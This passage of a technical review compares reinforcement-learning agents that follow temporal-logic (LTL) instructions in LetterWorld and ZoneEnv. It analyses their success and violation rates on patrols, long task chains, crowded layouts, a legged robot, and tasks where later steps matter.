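| Method | LetterWorld, 4 shorter formulas | LetterWorld, 4 longer formulas | ZoneEnv, 4 shorter formulas | ZoneEnv, 4 longer formulas |
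|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.62 / 0.07 | 0.24 / 0.20 | 0.57 / 0.17 | 0.16 / 0.13 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.87 / 0.03 | 0.65 / 0.11 | 0.88 / 0.05 | 0.70 / 0.09 |
| DeepLTL | 0.87 / 0.00 | 0.76 / 0.01 | 0.91 / 0.04 | 0.87 / 0.03 |
| RAD embeddings | 0.90 / 0.04 | 0.82 / 0.07 | 0.94 / 0.04 | 0.70 / 0.00 |
| GenZ-LTL | 0.98 / 0.00 | 0.95 / 0.00 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.98 / 0.01 |

(For LTL2Action in the last column, the paper prints averages of 0.12 and 0.17, but its four separate results average 0.16 and 0.13.)

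In LetterWorld, almost all of DeepLTL's failures are unfinished episodes. On the longer formulas, it left 23 per cent of episodes unfinished and violated the formula in 1 per cent. In ZoneEnv, violations account for nearly half of its failures on the shorter formulas. On the longer ZoneEnv formulas, RAD embeddings almost never violated the formula but left about 30 per cent of episodes unfinished. Even their successful runs took an average of 647 steps, out of a limit of 1,000.

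A finite run can break only nine of the 16 formulas, so the averages above understate the risk. These are the averages for those nine:

| Method | LetterWorld, 4 breakable formulas | ZoneEnv, 5 breakable formulas |
|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.48 / 0.27 | 0.47 / 0.23 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.71 / 0.08 | 0.84 / 0.06 |
| DeepLTL | 0.80 / 0.02 | 0.89 / 0.06 |
| RAD embeddings | 0.81 / 0.11 | 0.87 / 0.04 |
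| GenZ-LTL | 0.96 / 0.00 | 0.98 / 0.01 |

GenZ-LTL has the lowest violation rate in both worlds. More surprisingly, DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL have the same violation rate in ZoneEnv, 6 per cent. DeepLTL's policy receives the avoid set and trains with a penalty for entering it, while GCRL-LTL's policy learned only to reach goals and relies on a threshold rule to stay out of forbidden zones. If GCRL-LTL's code also counts recoverable contacts as violations, its true rate is below 6 per cent.

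In random ZoneEnv layouts, these results give no evidence that a training penalty prevents more violations than the threshold rule. DeepLTL's higher success rate seems to come from speed. It averaged 220 steps on the shorter formulas, compared with about 305 for GCRL-LTL. In LetterWorld, DeepLTL is better at avoiding forbidden letters, perhaps because the threshold rule there blocks one move and can send the agent onto another forbidden letter.

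DeepLTL was also faster than GenZ-LTL on the shorter ZoneEnv formulas. On ¬(magenta ∨ yellow) U (blue ∧ F green), it took 222 steps and violated the formula in 9 per cent of episodes, while GenZ-LTL took 253 steps and violated it in 2 per cent. One would expect this pattern from a fixed penalty, which lets a quicker route make up for some risk. The evidence is weak, though, because the step counts leave out failed episodes.

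### Long runs

An agent on patrol must keep obeying a prohibition long after a finite test would have ended. Guo and colleagues ran three methods on six endless instructions, for 750 moves in LetterWorld and 10,000 steps in ZoneEnv. The table shows the violation rate, with the average number of completed rounds in brackets. For the last instruction, the brackets instead show how many consecutive steps the robot had spent in yellow when the run ended.

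| Instruction | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | GCRL-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GF (e ∧ (¬a U f)) ∧ G ¬(c ∨ d) | 0.00 (209) | 0.04 (143) | 0.18 (42) |
| GF a ∧ GF b ∧ GF c ∧ G ¬(e ∨ f ∨ i) | 0.00 (102) | 0.09 (48) | 0.30 (23) |
| GF c ∧ GF a ∧ GF (e ∧ (¬f U g)) ∧ GF k ∧ G ¬(i ∨ j) | 0.00 (55) | 0.09 (19) | 0.30 (10) |
| GF blue ∧ GF green ∧ G ¬(yellow ∨ magenta) | 0.07 (55) | 0.39 (30) | 0.37 (30) |
| GF blue ∧ GF yellow ∧ GF green ∧ G ¬magenta | 0.03 (33) | 0.38 (16) | 0.40 (15) |
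| FG yellow ∧ G ¬(green ∨ blue ∨ magenta) | 0.03 (8,136) | 0.13 (7,337) | 0.14 (5,584) |

DeepLTL's violation rate in LetterWorld was near zero, but it did not stay there with ten times the exposure. In ZoneEnv, DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL were again about equal, and both violated the two patrol instructions in well over a third of the runs.

The same conversion as before gives each method's risk per 1,000 steps on the patrol between blue and green. If the risk is constant, as the conversion assumes, a robot with a violation rate of v over 10,000 steps drives for an average of 10,000 / −ln(1 − v) steps before its first violation.

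| Method | Violation rate over 10,000 steps | Risk per 1,000 steps | Average steps to first violation | Risk per completed round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenZ-LTL | 7% | 0.7% | 138,000 | 0.13% |
| DeepLTL | 39% | 4.8% | 20,000 | 1.6% |
| GCRL-LTL | 37% | 4.5% | 22,000 | 1.5% |

DeepLTL's risk per step is about seven times GenZ-LTL's. Its risk per round is about twelve times as high, because GenZ-LTL completes almost twice as many rounds in the same time. The last column is more useful for an operator who needs a certain number of rounds. Even GenZ-LTL, at 0.7 per cent per 1,000 steps, would break the prohibition in about half of all runs of 100,000 steps.

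The assumption of constant risk is probably wrong. The finite formula ¬(magenta ∨ yellow) U (blue ∧ F green) also forbids two colours, but only until the robot reaches blue. At the constant rates in the table, DeepLTL would violate it in about 1 per cent of episodes and GenZ-LTL in 0.2 per cent, but the measured rates were 9 and 2 per cent.

One explanation is that the first trip is the most dangerous part. The zones stay in place for the whole episode, so a robot that has driven one safe round can repeat it. The patrol also lets the robot start with whichever of blue and green is easier to reach. If this is right, the risk is higher in the first 1,000 steps than the table suggests and lower afterward, so the forecast for 100,000 steps would be too pessimistic. Recording the time of each violation would show whether the explanation is correct.

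The ranking for instructions to stay somewhere is less stable. Jackermeier and colleagues tested FG purple ∧ G ¬yellow for 1,000 steps and counted visits to the accepting state. StructLTL averaged 651 visits, DeepLTL 546 and GenZ-LTL 407, which puts GenZ-LTL behind DeepLTL rather than ahead of it. The test's length may partly explain this. In Guo and colleagues' runs, GenZ-LTL's final stay in yellow began after about 1,900 steps on average, by which point the 1,000-step test would have ended.

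### Longer chains of steps

Jackermeier and Abate used two kinds of long task in LetterWorld. In one, the agent visits twelve letters in order and nothing is forbidden. In the other, it visits six letters and must avoid one letter on the way to each.

| Task | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 letters, no prohibitions | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 6 letters, a prohibition at each step | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

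The second task has half as many goals, yet every method does worse on it. If each step fails independently with the same probability, the failure rate per step rises from 0.2 to 0.9 per cent for DeepLTL, from 0.6 to 7.7 per cent for GCRL-LTL, and from 1 to 29 per cent for LTL2Action. Avoiding forbidden letters is therefore much harder for these agents than following a long chain of goals. Some failures may still be timeouts, since detours around a letter take more moves.

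In ZoneEnv, Guo and colleagues tested chains of one to five steps with two of the four colours forbidden at each step, and doubled the time limit. GenZ-LTL kept its violation rate close to zero and its success rate high as the chains got longer, while DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL got worse. The paper shows these results only as plots.

Guo and colleagues attribute DeepLTL's decline to sequences longer than those it trained on, which had at most two steps in ZoneEnv. But in LetterWorld, DeepLTL trained on sequences of at most three steps and still succeeded in 95 per cent of episodes with six, so exceeding the training length can't be the whole explanation. The ZoneEnv chains also forbid half of the colours at every step and require steering, and small errors have more chances to accumulate. Training DeepLTL on five-step sequences and repeating the test would show how much of the decline comes from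 length.

On long ZoneEnv chains without prohibitions, GCRL-LTL did worst because it ran out of time, and LTL2Action did better than DeepLTL. The order was reversed in LetterWorld, so neither world alone is a good guide to how well a method performs on long chains.

### Larger zones and more forbidden propositions

Guo and colleagues tested larger and more numerous zones with single-step instructions that forbid two colours, such as ¬(blue ∨ green) U yellow. The default layout has four forbidden zones with a radius of 0.4 and a total area of about 2.0. Raising the radius to 0.6 increases that area to 4.5, while keeping the default radius but using five zones per forbidden colour increases it to 5.0. GenZ-LTL had the highest success rate and the lowest violation rate in these tests.

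Larger zones make the task harder by narrowing the gaps between obstacles, but they also make the target larger. Additional forbidden zones make it more likely that something blocks the direct route, without changing the target. The series with additional zones is therefore more relevant to a builder who expects a crowded workspace.

In LetterWorld, DeepLTL has trouble with many prohibitions at once. When Jackermeier and Abate gave it the instruction ¬(a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d ∨ e) U (f ∧ F g), which forbids five letters before reaching f, it succeeded in 82 per cent of episodes. It succeeded in 98 per cent on a much more complicated formula, with eleven different letters and an automaton of 656 states.

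A likely cause of the lower figure is training, because DeepLTL's LetterWorld curriculum never forbids more than three letters at a time. Impossible layouts can hardly explain it. Ten of the 49 squares are forbidden, but the chance that all four neighbours of a given square are among them is only about 0.1 per cent. Jackermeier and Abate don't say how many of the failures were violations.

The avoid set also grows when zones overlap. Guo and colleagues built a version of ZoneEnv with overlapping zones and instructions such as ¬(magenta ∨ yellow) U (blue ∧ green). The robot has to reach a place that is both blue and green while staying out of magenta and yellow, and 12 of the 16 possible assignments are forbidden. The lidar still measured each colour separately, so the policy had to learn from experience where two colours overlapped. GenZ-LTL succeeded more often than DeepLTL and committed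 fewer violations, even though Guo and colleagues had adapted DeepLTL's curriculum to overlapping zones.

### A robot with legs

The standard ZoneEnv robot has two controls, while the four-legged robot in Guo and colleagues' tests has eight, one for each joint. These are the success and violation rates on the five breakable formulas:

| Formula | GenZ-LTL, standard robot | GenZ-LTL, four legs | DeepLTL, four legs |
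|---|---|---|---|
| F blue ∧ (¬blue U (green ∧ F yellow)) | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.97 / 0.02 | 0.00 / 0.23 |
| ¬(magenta ∨ yellow) U (blue ∧ F green) | 0.97 / 0.02 | 0.91 / 0.09 | 0.03 / 0.39 |
| ¬green U ((blue ∨ magenta) ∧ (¬green U yellow)) | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.95 / 0.04 | 0.07 / 0.27 |
| ((green ∨ blue) → (¬yellow U magenta)) U yellow | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.98 / 0.00 | 0.24 / 0.05 |
| Formula 15 | 0.97 / 0.01 | 0.89 / 0.08 | 0.00 / 0.39 |

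GenZ-LTL's average violation rate rises from about 1 per cent on the simpler robot to about 5 per cent on the more complicated one. The instructions and the avoid sets are the same for both robots, so the increase comes from controlling the body. Someone who has measured violations on a simple robot can't assume the same rate for a more complicated one.

DeepLTL almost never completed a task with this robot, but it still violated two of the formulas in 39 per cent of episodes. Guo and colleagues blame the way it treats falls, for which it receives only a penalty, as it does for entering a forbidden zone. They kept the training settings and network sizes the same as for the standard robot, and acknowledge that the networks may be too small for the larger body. DeepLTL didn't learn to control this robot under those settings, so the result is little evidence of how it would treat avoid sets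 once it could walk.

### When later steps matter

GenZ-LTL does best in most of these comparisons, although its policy and planner consider only the current subgoal. This should lower its performance in Jackermeier and colleagues' variant of ZoneEnv, where entering purple removes all green zones, so a robot told to visit both colours can succeed only by going to green first.

The automaton does not encode this rule. For F purple ∧ F green, it accepts either order, so no avoid set contains purple. GenZ-LTL's planner compares "reach purple" with "reach green" and picks the one with the better score. Since the zones are placed randomly, it should pick purple about half of the time. With a longer instruction, purple can be an option at several stages, and the robot has to reject it each time. The second column below, which is not from the paper, gives the chance that an agent with no preference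 would make every choice correctly.

| Instruction | Choosing at random | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F purple ∧ F green | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| F ((purple ∨ red) ∧ F green) | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| F (green ∧ (¬red U yellow)) ∧ F purple | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| F (yellow ∨ purple ∨ red) ∧ (¬yellow U green) | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| (¬red U (yellow ∧ F green)) ∧ F purple | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
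| F purple ∧ F (red ∧ F (yellow ∧ (¬red U green))) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.81 |

GenZ-LTL succeeds almost exactly as often as it would if it chose its subgoals at random. It seems to carry out each subgoal reliably and to fail only because it picks the wrong one. DeepLTL and StructLTL receive the later steps as input, and both learned during training to postpone purple. Neither always does so, and DeepLTL fails more than half the time on the longest instruction, which has more steps than the sequences it trained on.

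Entering purple too early doesn't violate any of these formulas. The automaton never reaches a trap, and the robot keeps searching until the episode ends for a green zone that no longer exists. So the test shows that an agent that considers one subgoal at a time can make its task impossible, but not that it breaks more prohibitions. A designer who knows about the disappearing zones could require green before purple in the instruction, as in F purple ∧ F green ∧ (¬purple U green). Purple would then be in the avoid set, and GenZ-LTL's planner wouldn't offer it as a subgoal, until the robot reached green.

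Jackermeier and colleagues plot violation rates over the course of training and describe StructLTL's as generally lower than the other methods', but give no figures. Some of that advantage may be a side effect of the disappearing zones. Under ¬yellow U green, for instance, a robot that has made green disappear must stay out of yellow for the rest of the episode, so it has more time to enter yellow by accident.

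### How well the results agree and how far they reach

Most of these figures come from researchers comparing their new method with older ones. The main exception is a set of four formulas that Guo and colleagues and Jackermeier and colleagues both used, with different colour names. The table shows the average success rates.

| Method | Guo and colleagues | Jackermeier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
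| GenZ-LTL | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| GenZ-LTL without merged lidar readings | Not tested | 0.89 |
| StructLTL | Not tested | 0.96 |
| DeepLTL | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| LTL2Action | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The results agree to within 3 percentage points, even though the second group wrote its own implementation, trained for 20 million steps instead of 15 million, and used the world with disappearing zones. GenZ-LTL's high success rate is therefore not just a product of the original paper's tests.

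In the second row, GenZ-LTL without the merged readings does slightly worse than DeepLTL, even though it still trains with a hard constraint. Its lead in success in this comparison therefore seems to come from the simpler input. It is unclear whether the simpler input also explains its low violation rate, because the second group published no violation figures for individual methods. In Guo and colleagues' own ablation, the version without merged readings was still safer than DeepLTL.

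The comparisons also involve few independent researchers. Jackermeier and Abate, who developed DeepLTL, also helped write StructLTL and SemLTL, and Guo and colleagues wrote both GenZ-LTL and the SpecRLBench benchmark. Almost all the tests with published violation rates use LetterWorld or versions of ZoneEnv, where the only things to avoid are stationary letters and coloured circles.

In all of these experiments, the simulator also supplies correct labels. If a camera supplied them instead, its mistakes could easily affect the violation rate more than the choice of method does. Suppose the camera misses one forbidden zone in 20, and the direct route crosses such a zone in one layout out of five. Missed zones alone would cause violations in about 1 per cent of episodes, which matches GenZ-LTL's total violation rate in ZoneEnv.

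Guo and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car could produce the merged "reach" and "avoid" readings using image segmentation, which assigns each part of a camera image to a category such as "pedestrian" or "lane". They didn't test this. Abate and colleagues likewise leave real robots with unknown labelling functions to future work.
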